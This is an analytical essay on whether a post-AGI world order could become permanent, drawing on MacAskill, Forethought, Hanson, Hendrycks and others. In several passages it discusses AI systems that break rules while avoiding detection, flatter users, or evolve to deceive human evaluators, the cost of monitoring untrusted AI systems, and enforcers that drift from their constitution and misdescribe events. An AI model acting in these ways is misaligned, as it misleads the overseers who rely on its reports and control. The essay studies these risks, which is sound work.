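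An AGI that enforced a constitution would not need a successor. MacAskill thinks that if people stayed in charge, the technology that follows AGI could end ageing, or let rulers run as software and copy themselves. Rulers who still chose to die could design AI successors that shared their values, and perhaps choose the values of their biological children. Rulers could also alter their own minds, for instance to make themselves permanently certain of a religion.

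The same technology could make subjects loyal from birth. MacAskill expects that a future dictator would not need to spy on a population designed to support him. This would also undermine Wendt's argument that unequal rule is unstable, because people designed to accept low status would not struggle for recognition. But it would not end every struggle over the future, because the power to amend the constitution or choose the next generation's values would be much like the power that heirs fight over now.

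### The cost of watching everyone

A government that had not designed its citizens might want to watch them. As an extreme case, Forethought considers assigning an AI system to watch each person at all times. In 2022, eight A100 chips rented for about $10 an hour and together probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain. Watching 8 billion people at that price would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output in 2022. It would also take 64 billion chips, and the chips that existed then could have run only a few million such systems.

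Constant surveillance would therefore be affordable only if computing became much cheaper. Forethought cites estimates that the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. If this continued after 2022, the eight chips would now rent for between $1 and $5 an hour, and watching everyone would cost between $72 trillion and $340 trillion a year. These figures are extrapolations, and strong demand for AI chips may have kept actual rents higher. The price would have to fall about 290-fold from its 2022 level to bring the annual cost down to $2.4 trillion, the world's military spending in 2023. At the cited rates, this would happen between 2032 and 2054.

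Better software could bring the date forward. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the computing power needed to train an AI model to a given standard falls by about two-thirds each year. If the computing power needed to run the model fell as fast, four years of progress would cut the cost of watching everyone to less than $9 trillion a year, even at 2022 chip prices. But savings in training may not carry over to running a model. Also, no AI system in 2022 could have done a human watcher's job, so some of the progress has gone into making an AI watcher possible rather than reducing its cost.

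A government would also save money by using simple programs for most of the surveillance. If the programs referred only 1 per cent of each person's time to human-level watchers for review, those watchers would cost $7 trillion a year at 2022 prices. Forethought thinks even that much surveillance may be unnecessary, because a dominant institution has to prevent only a few kinds of action, and some of them, such as building a rival army, are hard to hide.

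The price of computing is therefore unlikely to prevent the surveillance of humans for long. AI systems are harder to monitor, because cheaper computing also increases their number. If every untrusted AI system needed a monitor of equal size, monitoring would always take as much computing power as running the systems themselves, however cheap computing became. A dominant institution would then have to keep untrusted systems few or weak.

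### How short-term power could become permanent

Rulers would not need all this technology from the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which each period of secure power gives rulers time to secure a longer one. A world government might first be fairly sure of lasting ten years, and could use that time to develop the means to last another twenty, then another forty, and so on. Forethought's 2023 report adds that this would spread out the cost and let rulers decide later exactly what to make permanent.

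How long a world government could last depends on its risk of losing power in each period. Suppose the risk is 5 per cent in the first ten years, 5 per cent in the next twenty, 5 per cent in the next forty, and so on, with each period twice as long as the one before. The government would have a 42 per cent chance of surviving the first seventeen periods, which total about 1.3 million years. If the risk stayed at 5 per cent per decade instead, it would have practically no chance of lasting that long.

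But making each period twice as long as the last is not enough to make power permanent. If the risk stays at 5 per cent per period, the government has only about a 25 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, and its chance of lasting longer falls towards zero. If the risk also halved from one period to the next, the government would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting forever.

Past rulers had similar motives. MacAskill gives many examples of rulers who crushed their opponents to entrench their power, including Elizabeth I, Stalin and Pol Pot. Yet premodern states did not become more secure as they aged. The idea of escape velocity therefore depends on AGI giving rulers ways to keep power that earlier rulers lacked. MacAskill thinks a government may already be able to start the process, because AGI could arrive within the time it can expect to hold power by ordinary methods.

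### Whether a world government would decay

A world government could also fail without an enemy. In the Overcoming Bias post *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that organisations without competitors may decay. He compares them to large software systems. Programmers keep adding features and adapting the software to new conditions, until its parts depend on one another so much that any change becomes difficult. Tidying it up helps for a while, but they almost always have to discard it and start again.

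Hanson sees a similar pattern in law, where rules accumulate until someone like the emperor Justinian simplifies them. Industries dominated by a few firms innovate less, and older firms grow more slowly than young ones. He contrasts these cases with open industries and whole ecosystems, which keep improving even though their firms and organisms die. He does not claim to know which group a world government would belong to, and asks whether a simple system with few connections between its parts would be safer.

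Some of Hanson's evidence suggests that a decayed institution could last. He notes that the death rate of firms does not seem to depend on their age, even though older firms grow more slowly. Slow growth is dangerous mainly when competitors grow faster, and a singleton would have no competitors. Constant change also causes much of the decay in software. An institution that halted technological progress would need fewer changes, and it could restore an earlier version if the current one became unmanageable.

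However, a stored version would be useful only if it could still deal with current conditions. A speaker in *A Brief Chat on World Government*, an online dialogue, argues that organisations without rivals get worse until they can barely function, and then collapse when two crises come at once. Suppose serious crises each last two years and begin independently, once every fifty years on average. Two would overlap about once every 1,300 years, and three about once every 65,000 years. An institution with few reserves might therefore seem stable for a thousand years and then collapse, but one with large reserves could last much longer.

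People would also find it harder to notice the decay. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that a world state would reduce competition between governments and leave people with almost nowhere else to go. When people emigrate, their government can see that it is failing and has a reason to improve. A world government could let regions run themselves differently and let people move between them, but it would have to protect those freedoms even when the results made it look bad.

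Rot is a serious risk for a singleton run by humans, but it does not seem inevitable. Hanson later worried about the opposite danger. Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt* describes a world government that pursues bad values efficiently, perhaps by using betting markets to choose its policies. If such markets keep the government competent, they could also keep it in power.

### Whether totalitarian rule would end at the succession

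*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the fall of most totalitarian states to war, resistance and failed succession. Caplan puts particular weight on succession. In a 2008 Econlib post, he estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes Caplan's estimate as a 5 per cent risk of perpetual totalitarianism and considers the true risk much lower. But Caplan's estimate is for a regime that lasts at least a thousand years, not forever. If a regime faced a constant risk of collapse that gave it even odds of lasting a thousand years, its chance of lasting a million years would be about 1 in 10^301.

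Caplan's low estimate combines the chance that such a regime will emerge with the chance that it will then last a thousand years, so it does not mean he thinks the regime would be fragile. He might put the first chance at 10 per cent and the second at 50 per cent, or the reverse. He also names conditions that would make totalitarian rule more stable, including having no freer countries to compare it with, better surveillance and longer lives for its leaders.

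Succession is a weak reason to doubt that a regime run by reliably aligned AI would last, because the regime would not depend on any mortal leader. It remains a strong reason for doubt if humans control the AI, since even a dictator who never aged could fall in a coup if his rivals gained access to the systems that enforced his rule.

### Central failures and unnoticed errors

Forethought says cybersecurity is its main uncertainty about whether a dominant institution could keep control of military power. If a single system controlled every army, a cyberattack that would be a local problem in a divided world might be a global one. For example, somebody who could send false orders to all the enforcers at once could seize power without an army of their own.

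Forethought expects the institution to prevent people from building computer viruses. It also thinks harmful programs are unlikely to evolve by accident, as biological viruses do, because error correction removes the copying mistakes that evolution needs. But error correction would not remove weaknesses in the original design, or stop a trusted official from exploiting one.

To make a sudden takeover less likely, the institution could divide its forces into ten groups with different designs and no common source of orders. If each group had a 1 per cent chance each year of falling under an enemy's control, independently of the others, and always recovered within the year, an enemy would control a majority only about once in five billion years. But without a common source of orders, the groups might disagree about what the constitution means and fight a civil war.

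Errors that nobody notices are harder to guard against. Forethought argues that an attempt to overthrow the institution would probably require many suspicious actions, giving the watchers many chances to catch it. If a plot took ten steps, and the watchers had an independent 90 per cent chance of noticing each one, only one plot in ten billion would escape notice. With a thousand plots a year, one would escape every ten million years on average. But if one plot in a million used a method the watchers could not recognise, one would escape every thousand years on average.

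Forethought adds that the institution would learn from each mistake and become harder to fool. But it could learn only from mistakes that it noticed and survived. The enforcers might, for example, gradually adopt a wrong reading of the constitution and then describe events to fit it. Reloading the original AGI would help only if somebody gave it an accurate account of what had happened. A country that misleads itself can still learn the truth from foreign journalists, rival governments or people who have left. A singleton would have no such outsiders, so it would have to preserve independent sources of information and keep its enforcers from controlling them.

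## Whether many independent powers could reach a lasting balance

A world of many independent powers would keep the foreign critics that a singleton lacks, but also the foreign rivals that have brought down many states. It could last only if no power could overrun the others, and its values could last only if competition did not reward powers for giving them up.

### How defence dominance could freeze a balance

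Defence dominance means that territory and resources are much easier to hold than to seize. In the 2025 Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that if this remained true at technological maturity, a balance of power could last indefinitely without a ruler over the powers. Each power could keep whatever it held when the balance began, so the initial division would matter greatly.

Earlier periods of defence dominance all ended when new weapons and tactics overcame the defenders' advantage. The land walls of Constantinople kept attackers out for about a thousand years, until Ottoman cannon broke through them in 1453. Trenches and machine guns held the Western Front almost still for most of the First World War, but in 1940 German tanks and aircraft defeated France in six weeks. MacAskill's argument therefore relies on technological maturity, when there would be no new weapons left to invent. Nobody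 knows whether the final set of weapons would favour attackers or defenders.

Even a strong defence can fail against a much larger attacker. Suppose an attacker has to spend ten times as much as the defender to win. Two powers of equal size are then safe from each other. But if one grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster than the other, it will be ten times as large after about 2,300 years and can conquer its neighbour. If the attacker had to spend a thousand times as much, the neighbour would be safe for about 6,900 years. A defensive advantage therefore makes a balance last only if the powers' growth rates converge or growth stops.

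A power might also be impossible to conquer but easy to destroy. Nuclear-armed states mostly protect themselves by threatening to retaliate, and that can fail through accident or misjudgement. Ten powers form 45 pairs. If each pair had a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of starting a war that ended civilisation, the chance of civilisation lasting a thousand years would be only about 1 per cent. For a balance to last, protection against both destruction and conquest must take few resources, and without a common authority each power would have to provide its own.

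### Why competition might change values

A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay, asks whether natural selection would act on several undying institutions with conflicting values. Selection does not require genes. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives three conditions for it, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

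- Members of a population differ from one another.
- Later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Some variants spread faster than others.

States, companies, AI systems and ideas can all meet these conditions. Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which gives the change in the average level of any trait, z, from one generation to the next:

change in average z = [Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)] / average w

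Here w is fitness, the number of successors a member leaves, and Δz is the difference in the trait between a member and its successors. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if members with more of the trait leave more successors. E(w × Δz) is the average effect of changes in the trait as members pass it on. Intentions do not appear in the equation, so a trait can spread even if nobody wants it to.

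Small differences in growth rate produce large differences in size if they last. Suppose one group spends a little on art or on protecting wildlife, and this makes its continuously compounded growth rate 0.1 percentage points a year lower than a rival's. After 10,000 years, the rival's size relative to the group's will have grown by a factor of e^(0.001 × 10,000), or about 22,000. A rival that began at one millionth of the group's size would catch up after about 13,800 years, which is early in the life of a stable state meant to last a million years.

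In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines minds that run on computers and replace parts of themselves with specialised programs that do the same work more efficiently. If play or even conscious experience added nothing to a mind's output, minds that lacked it might come to outnumber the rest. The economy could keep thriving even if no conscious beings remained to enjoy it. Bostrom argues that only a singleton could reliably control this kind of evolution. He also suggests that some human pleasures might survive because they are useful, for instance as displays that are hard to fake.

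### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to select for selfish AI systems, meaning ones that spread at other people's expense, whether or not they intend to. An AI system that will never break the law has fewer options than one that merely avoids getting caught, so a company that uses the second kind may earn more. Its rivals then copy the design. Selection could also be much faster than in biology, since millions or even billions of AI generations might pass within a human lifetime.

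AI systems that design their successors would speed this up further. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares three kinds of evolution: ordinary natural selection, evolution in which successors inherit what their predecessors learnt, and evolution in which the system itself produces and selects new variants. If learning is effective enough, each kind adapts faster than the one before. The paper warns that improvements might then arrive faster than anyone could check their safety.

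However, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI systems for satisfying their users. Animals evolved a drive to take resources from rivals because they competed for food and territory, whereas a commercial AI system succeeds by pleasing its customers. On this view, AI systems are more likely to flatter their users than to seize resources from rivals.

This is a fair description of much of today's market, but a product can please users without serving them. Hendrycks notes that merely appearing useful can also help a product spread. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own descendants. If deceiving human evaluators helps a system reproduce more than its real ability alone would, evolution in the model selects for both ability and deception. Judging systems by purely objective criteria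 could reduce the danger, but important parts of alignment are hard to measure objectively.

Selection can also favour AI systems that help people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) assumes that alignment slows an AI system's reproduction in the short run, but finds that it can protect against risks that affect many systems at once. Suppose, for illustration, that unaligned systems multiply by 10 per cent a year, but every twentieth year a shared disaster destroys 90 per cent of them. Aligned systems multiply by only 5 per cent a year, but people protect them from the disaster. After twenty years, the unaligned population is 61 per cent of its original size and the aligned population is 265 per cent. Aligned systems have this advantage only if the protection goes mainly to them. In the paper's model, selection favours no alignment at all if the benefit is targeted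 below a minimum accuracy. The advantage would presumably also shrink if AI systems stopped needing people's help to recover.

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that even careful control of AI would eventually fail, an argument they call "substrate-needs convergence". Machinery that can maintain and reproduce itself will vary, and the variants whose effects on the world help them persist will spread. Machines tolerate, and sometimes benefit from, conditions deadly to people, such as extreme temperatures or air without oxygen. Over time, the machinery would therefore change the environment to suit itself. Landry and Ellen think no control system could prevent this, because it would have to predict and correct far more interactions than it could model.

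If they are right, a singleton would be no safer than a balance of powers. But the last step of their argument sets too high a standard for the control system, which needs only to remove harmful variants faster than they spread. A variant that spreads by 1 per cent a year dies out if inspectors remove 2 per cent of it a year. The inspectors would therefore not necessarily lose, but the danger is still serious over a million years, because inspection would itself favour variants that they cannot recognise.

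Most of this dispute is about the goals of AI systems, but selection would also act on the states and companies that own them. An army of perfectly obedient AI systems could help a ruthless state defeat a kinder one.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose their influence under competition even if no AI system seized power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Wages make up about 60 per cent of the United States' economic output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and an ideology that ruins its followers usually loses out to others. If AI systems took over all these roles, economies, cultures and states would no longer depend on people, and votes and consumer choices would have less force.

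The losses could reinforce one another. A company that replaced its workers could use its profits to lobby against laws protecting human jobs. A state that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations that keep people in charge to fall behind those that do not. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that people would probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before independent AI systems. If those teams' work was cheaper but reflected human values less well, values could begin to shift while people still seemed to be in control.

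Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they might be unable to afford food or land because AI systems could use the same resources more profitably. The researchers consider the loss of influence effectively irreversible, and either outcome could be an existential catastrophe. A lasting balance between states would not prevent that loss, since each state could keep its borders while its people lost all power.

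How quickly this happened would depend on how much keeping people in charge slowed a country's growth. If growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower, the country would take about 2,300 years to fall to a tenth of its initial size relative to its rivals. If it were five points slower, the fall would take 46 years. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect slower growth, including the speed of AI decisions and the ease of copying AI workers, but they do not estimate how much slower it would be. Strong defences could let a country grow slowly without being conquered, but they would not keep out cheaper foreign goods or more persuasive foreign media.

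The scenario also depends on AI progress continuing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming, openly or not, that technology keeps advancing while society is disrupted. Serious unrest or economic collapse could interrupt AI development. That might give people time to respond, but it would hardly be a lasting balance.

### What could stop selection

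If the main replies to the selection argument are right, competition might end too soon, or favour the wrong values too weakly, to decide the outcome.

Shulman argues that settlers who want to fill the universe with happy lives could compete almost equally with settlers who care only about expansion. The first group would expand as fast as possible and start creating happy lives only once they had nowhere left to go. Until then, their probes would only have to carry extra instructions, which might increase their data by one part in a billion. He suggests that this could slow them by one part in a trillion, so after ten billion light-years they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind.

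This reply is strong for values that concern what happens at the end, but it works less well for values that limit how someone competes. Settlers who refused to deceive, to strike first or to build probes that might suffer would be at a disadvantage throughout the expansion, like Hendrycks's law-abiding AI system. Waiting also takes discipline. That might be easier for a programmed probe than for people, but the probe would have to keep its instructions unchanged for billions of years.

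The end of growth would limit the effect of small advantages. Suppose one group grows by 2 per cent a year and another by 2.1 per cent, starting from roughly the energy humanity uses now. The faster group would be using the Sun's entire output within about 1,500 years, but its lead would be only fourfold. Even if it kept growing at that rate until it used every star in ten billion galaxies, its lead would be only about fortyfold. The 22,000-fold shift therefore needs far more growth than seems possible in the universe, unless overall growth is much slower than 2 per cent. An advantage of a full percentage point would have a much larger effect, since a group growing by 3 per cent would lead one growing by 2 per cent by a factor of about 27,000 when it reached the Sun's output.

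Once nobody can grow, a power can gain resources only from another power. Defence dominance would prevent it from taking them by force. Patient powers might still buy out impatient ones, and MacAskill accepts that trade and gifts could change who holds which resources. Competition would then continue through voluntary transfers, but a power could stay out of it by never selling its essential resources.

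Error correction would also let digital systems copy their goals almost perfectly, which would bring the second term of the Price equation, E(w × Δz), close to zero. However, existing differences between groups would remain, so a faster-growing group could still overtake the rest without any mutation. A losing power might also change its own values to catch up, as a company copies a successful rival.

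Near-perfect copying would at least limit the contest to values that somebody holds or chooses to adopt. Forethought's 2023 report suggests that values might stabilise by default if civilisation reached technological maturity, people stopped dying, anyone could easily align AI systems with any goal, and those systems were equally good at gaining resources whatever their final goal. Selection would then have little effect on values, but the last condition is the most doubtful, for the same reason that Shulman's reply works better for ends than for means.

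### Selection at the frontier of space

Space gives competitors more room to grow, and those at the frontier could reach new resources first. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models settlers who land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there, then launch "seeds" towards others. Hanson assumes that settlers vary in what they want, that each colony acts independently, and that whoever reaches an empty oasis first keeps it.

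The expected number of new colonies from each old one is G = N/A, where N is the number of seeds it launches and A is the number needed for one to survive the journey. At the leading edge of settlement, G must equal 1. If it were higher, some colonies could leave a little earlier or send their seeds a little further and still grow in number, and they would pull ahead to become the new leading edge. This competition would continue until G fell to 1, so a colony able to launch a million seeds would send them on journeys that only one in a million survives.

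*The Great Filter*, another essay by Hanson, describes the same pressure on settlers who travel too slowly, stay too long or choose not to multiply, because others come to outnumber them. Hanson (2008) later argues that the result depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. If they coordinate only locally, as animals do, selection will shape the frontier.

Hanson's result depends on many generations of settlement, and there may be very few. According to MacAskill, the energy the Sun emits in minutes or hours could probably send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. *Space races* points out that such long-range settlement involves few generations and uses limited resources, so competition within it might lead to different strategies. Crossing the galaxy in steps of ten light-years would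 take about 10,000 steps. If each step had a one-in-a-million chance of changing the settlers' goals, about 1 per cent of lineages would change goals on the way, compared with one in a million if each made a single direct flight.

A faster group also gains less in open space than in an economy with compound growth. The volume it can settle grows with the cube of its speed, so travelling 1 per cent faster gives it about 3 per cent more volume. In an endless universe, the faster group could eventually surround the slower one and take nearly everything beyond it. The expansion of the universe prevents this by carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Shulman's settlers could therefore lose very little, though settlers with scruples that slowed them considerably might still lose a great deal.

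### Whether star systems could defend themselves

MacAskill thinks widespread settlement could make defence dominance permanent. If star systems were very hard to capture, whoever received them first could hold them indefinitely, so a balance between powers could be very stable even if the original allocation was very unfair. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Even a carefully designed allocation might rest on mistaken principles.

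Distance would make both government and diplomacy too slow to manage a crisis. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years, and a question and answer across the whole galaxy would take about 200,000 years. Settlers who all carried copies of the same treaty-enforcing AI might keep the peace without exchanging messages, but only if every copy kept its original goals and interpreted the treaty the same way.

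Defenders would have some large advantages. They could use the whole energy output of their star, while invaders would have to bring their equipment with them and slow down before occupying anything. Invaders would also have to rely on old information. If they attacked from ten light-years away at 90 per cent of the speed of light, they would aim using ten-year-old light and arrive eleven years later. Habitats that changed course at random could be almost impossible to hit from that distance.

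Planets cannot change course so easily. A one-kilogram object moving at 90 per cent of the speed of light carries as much energy as 28 million tons of TNT. Fired from ten light-years away, it would arrive about 13 months after the light from its launch, and the defenders might not notice such a small object. It could be much easier to destroy an inhabited planet than to capture the system around it. In that case, the division of star systems could last even if attacks killed many of the people living in them.

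In *Dark Skies* (2020), Daniel Deudney expects colonies within the solar system to become independent rivals, and warns that they could turn asteroid defences into weapons against one another. He therefore opposes large-scale settlement for now. Short distances make this danger more pressing than interstellar war. Mars is only minutes away by radio, and a colony there could threaten the Earth long before anyone settled another star.

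In *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018), Phil Torres argues that people who settled different stars would diverge into many species with different bodies, beliefs and goals. No common police force could protect them from one another across such distances. Each civilisation would have reason to fear an attack and might decide to strike first. Torres concludes that settlement could produce endless catastrophic wars, so we should delay or avoid it.

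His conclusion depends heavily on the balance between attack and defence. If a first strike could safely destroy a rival, even a peaceful civilisation might feel forced to attack. If some of the rival's habitats would always survive to retaliate, striking first would make the attacker less safe. But a few civilisations might attack anyway, for ideological reasons or because they didn't understand the odds. Among billions of inhabited systems, such attackers would probably appear somewhere even if they were very rare, so a lasting balance would have to stop wars from spreading as well as discourage them.

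Containment also makes settlement useful against disasters. Suppose each settled system has a 0.1 per cent chance per century of being wiped out and founds a new settlement every 10,000 years on average. While there is room to expand, the chance that one system and all its descendants eventually die out is the loss rate divided by the founding rate, or 10 per cent. If ten independent systems exist at the start, the chance that all ten and their descendants die out is one in ten billion.

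Like Sandberg and Armstrong's backup copies, settlements protect one another only if disasters strike them independently, which gives settlers a reason to use different AI systems. But variety also allows selection to operate, and it is why Torres expects war. Settlement therefore helps civilisation survive more than it helps any particular values survive.

### Aliens and the isolation of galaxies

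Even if our descendants established a lasting balance or formed a singleton, they might eventually meet an alien civilisation. Forethought's 2023 report treats alien civilisations as the main exception to its claims about stability, because they could already be more powerful at first contact.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Robin Hanson and three colleagues, estimates when we might meet a fast-expanding civilisation. Humanity seems to have appeared early, since many stars will shine for trillions of years. Hanson and his colleagues suggest that this is because fast-expanding civilisations will fill the universe and leave no empty places for later ones to evolve. They fitted a model of this process to the history of life on Earth and the absence of visible aliens. The model implies that we would meet such a civilisation in about 200 million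 to two billion years.

This estimate rests on one example of intelligent life and a disputed way of reasoning from our own existence. Tristan Cook extended the model in 2022 and found that the results depend strongly on the method of reasoning. Still, if the model is roughly right, aliens pose little threat to a stable state over a million years but a serious threat over a billion.

First contact would make even a singleton one of several powers. If both sides had reached technological maturity and defence took far fewer resources than attack, their borders might stay fixed where they met. Each civilisation in the 2021 model would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, so it would still have an enormous territory within fixed borders. If attack took fewer resources than defence, a civilisation that had been stable for a billion years could fall to an enemy it had never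 been able to study.

The accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually separate powers in different groups of galaxies. Ord calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that after about 150 billion years, not even light sent from one group will ever reach another. A civilisation that lasted a trillion years would therefore spend about 85 per cent of that time beyond the reach of anyone in another group.

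Isolation would also end competition between groups of galaxies, so faster-growing values in one group could no longer displace those in another. Powers within the same group could still compete, because gravity holds its galaxies together, as it does the Milky Way and Andromeda. Any powers that shared those two galaxies would still need a balance or a common ruler for as long as their resources lasted.

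## Making stability compatible with correcting mistakes

The founders of a lasting order would probably get some things wrong, whether they set up a singleton or a balance of powers. An order firm enough to prevent every catastrophe might also preserve their mistakes. If they left it open to change, later generations could correct those mistakes, but could also discard what the founders got right, including the protection against catastrophe.

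Past constitutions illustrate the dangers of making rules too hard or too easy to change. In 1669 John Locke helped write a constitution for the colony of Carolina that was meant never to be altered. It gave every free man absolute power over his slaves. The colonists never fully accepted it, but an AI system built to enforce it could have kept it in force to this day. Germany's constitution of 1919 had the opposite weakness, because a two-thirds majority in parliament could change almost any part of it. In March 1933, with the Communist deputies under arrest or in hiding, parliament used that power to let Hitler's government make laws on its own, even laws that broke the constitution.

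### Stability with exceptions

A middle course, described in Forethought's 2023 report, is an institution that stays open to change through voting and moral reflection but resists every other source of change. People who are very unsure what the future should look like could still want such an institution, because it would protect the conditions for working that out. They might also want to rule out a few outcomes permanently, such as the use of weapons that could destroy civilisation or the lock-in of bad values.

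Founders would need many of the same tools to protect open debate as to impose a creed. For example, a system that can stop every coup can also stop every revolution against a bad government. The founders would also have to say exactly which changes they endorse. If a persuasive AI system talked most voters into abolishing elections, the enforcers would have to decide whether the voters had changed their minds after reflection or been tricked. That judgement is as hard as telling learning from drift in a single AI system.

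An endorsed source of change could also disappear. In his 2025 Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations who grow up without a strong push towards their parents' views. If people could choose their children's values, and most new citizens were AI systems designed to agree with existing citizens, elections could continue without changing anything. He also warns that a world that committed itself only to a few minimal moral norms might still slide into a much fuller lock-in.

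### What unamendable clauses protect, and what defeats them

Two-thirds majorities in the Bundestag and the Bundesrat can amend most of Germany's Basic Law of 1949, and have done so more than 60 times. But Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the principle that the states take part in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy.

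Because the clause protects general principles, it leaves room to correct details. Germany must have states, but not any particular ones, so three could merge to form Baden-Württemberg in 1952. An error in the principles would be much harder to correct. If federalism turned out to be a mistake, no parliamentary majority could lawfully abolish it. Article 146 allows the German people to replace the whole Basic Law with a new constitution, but lawyers disagree about whether the protected principles would bind the new constitution too.

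Somebody also has to decide what the clause forbids. In 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld an amendment that let a body appointed by parliament review secret telephone surveillance in place of the courts. Three of the eight judges thought the amendment violated Article 79(3).

Honduras's 1982 constitution banned presidents from seeking re-election and forbade anyone to amend the ban. On 22 April 2015 the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court struck down the ban, and the country went from having some of the toughest presidential term limits in the world to having none, according to Landau (2015), in *Honduras*. Landau and Sheppard (2015) point out that the same political forces had ousted President Manuel Zelaya in 2009 for allegedly trying to change it. They compare the decision to one in Nicaragua, where a court controlled by President Daniel Ortega struck down term limits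 using a doctrine meant to protect constitutions from improper amendments.

Other clauses have failed because someone used force or a ruler changed his mind. Ukraine's constitution forbids amendments that would violate the country's territorial integrity, but this could not stop Russia from annexing Crimea in 2014. Denmark's King's Law of 1665 established absolute monarchy for all time, and lasted until Frederick VII gave up absolute power in 1848. An AGI that reliably enforced such clauses could prevent most of these failures. But it would protect bad clauses as well as good ones, and might have kept Denmark an absolute monarchy to this day.

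### The long reflection

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity postpone permanent decisions. It would first reach existential security, then spend a long time working out what is valuable, and only then try to achieve it. He and MacAskill call the middle stage the long reflection. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) cites a research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute that suggests this stage might last tens of thousands of years.

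In the comments on Wei Dai's 2026 post *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord wrote that he would ideally allow thousands of years for the process. He calculates that humanity could take up to millions of years before it lost an appreciable fraction of its future. He would not give the process a formal structure, because that might increase the chance of getting stuck. People would delay radical steps, such as building superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every field) or spreading through the galaxy, until they could show that the risk was low or unavoidable.

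Felix Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that only authoritarian institutions could make people give up short-term gains for so long. He also asks why a society that had done so for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. Other critics argue that everyday choices add up to changes that are too hard to reverse, so a ban on irreversible change would have to restrict almost every part of life. If ending the reflection required near-consensus, a small minority could prolong it forever.

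Ord thinks that critics such as Robin Hanson are attacking a straw man, since neither Ord nor MacAskill proposed to ban all new technology. This reply answers much of the worry about intrusive government. Commerce and engineering could continue, so it also partly answers the objection that people reason worse when they no longer suffer for their mistakes in war, commerce and engineering. It doesn't address slow changes that nobody would call radical, such as the gradual disappearance of a religion, or the minority that refuses to stop.

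Dai objects that time to think is not enough, because people are bad at philosophy, overconfident about it, driven by status and easy to manipulate. He thinks nothing can ensure that the reflection stays on course until people have largely corrected these flaws, so full existential security would come near the end of the reflection, not before it as Ord suggests. Ord accepts that removing every trap first is a simplification, but expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. That seems optimistic, given that the German parliament handed Hitler its powers less than eight weeks after he became chancellor.

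### Viatopia

MacAskill now favours a more general idea, which he calls viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes it as a halfway stage when society is on course for one of the best futures it could have, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. The long reflection is one possible version. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which aims at a particular ideal society, and with protopianism, which tackles the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks we can't use protopianism to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

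A viatopia would have things that help with almost any goal, such as material abundance, the ability to avoid war and very low catastrophic risk. It would also keep many futures possible, help better arguments win over time, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements.

A protopian would want most of this too, so the idea is mainly useful where the items conflict, but MacAskill does not yet rank them. Keeping options open conflicts with low catastrophic risk whenever one of the options is a dangerous technology. Requiring stability brings back the original dilemma. A society would also struggle to tell whether it was on track for a near-best future without some idea of what that future is. MacAskill calls his list provisional and plans to describe viatopia more concretely in later essays.

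The two proposals also differ in timing. Ord wants the reflection to come before superintelligence, since humanity does not have to take the risk of building it yet. MacAskill offers viatopia as a goal for a society already in the transition to superintelligence.

### How long to wait before fixing the rules

An illustrative model, with invented numbers, shows when waiting is worth the risk. Suppose a civilisation's basic law has a 60 per cent chance of being good. Each decade, a review has a 10 per cent chance of repairing a bad law and a 2 per cent chance of spoiling a good one. If p is the chance that the law is good now, the chance a decade later is

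0.98p + 0.1(1 − p)

This rises from 60 per cent to about 82 per cent after 200 years. It never exceeds 83 per cent, the level at which repairs and mistakes balance.

Until the founders make the law permanent, the civilisation also faces some risk of catastrophe each decade. Suppose making it permanent ends both that risk and all further review. The table shows the chance that the civilisation survives and ends up with a good law.

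| Catastrophe risk per decade | Fix the law now | Wait 6 decades | Wait 20 decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 60% | 70% | 74% |
| 2% | 60% | 64% | 54% |
| 5% | 60% | 53% | 29% |

At a risk of 0.5 per cent, waiting two centuries is clearly better than fixing the law now. At 2 per cent, waiting two centuries is worse than fixing it now, but waiting sixty years is still better. Above about 4.5 per cent, even a decade's delay does harm.

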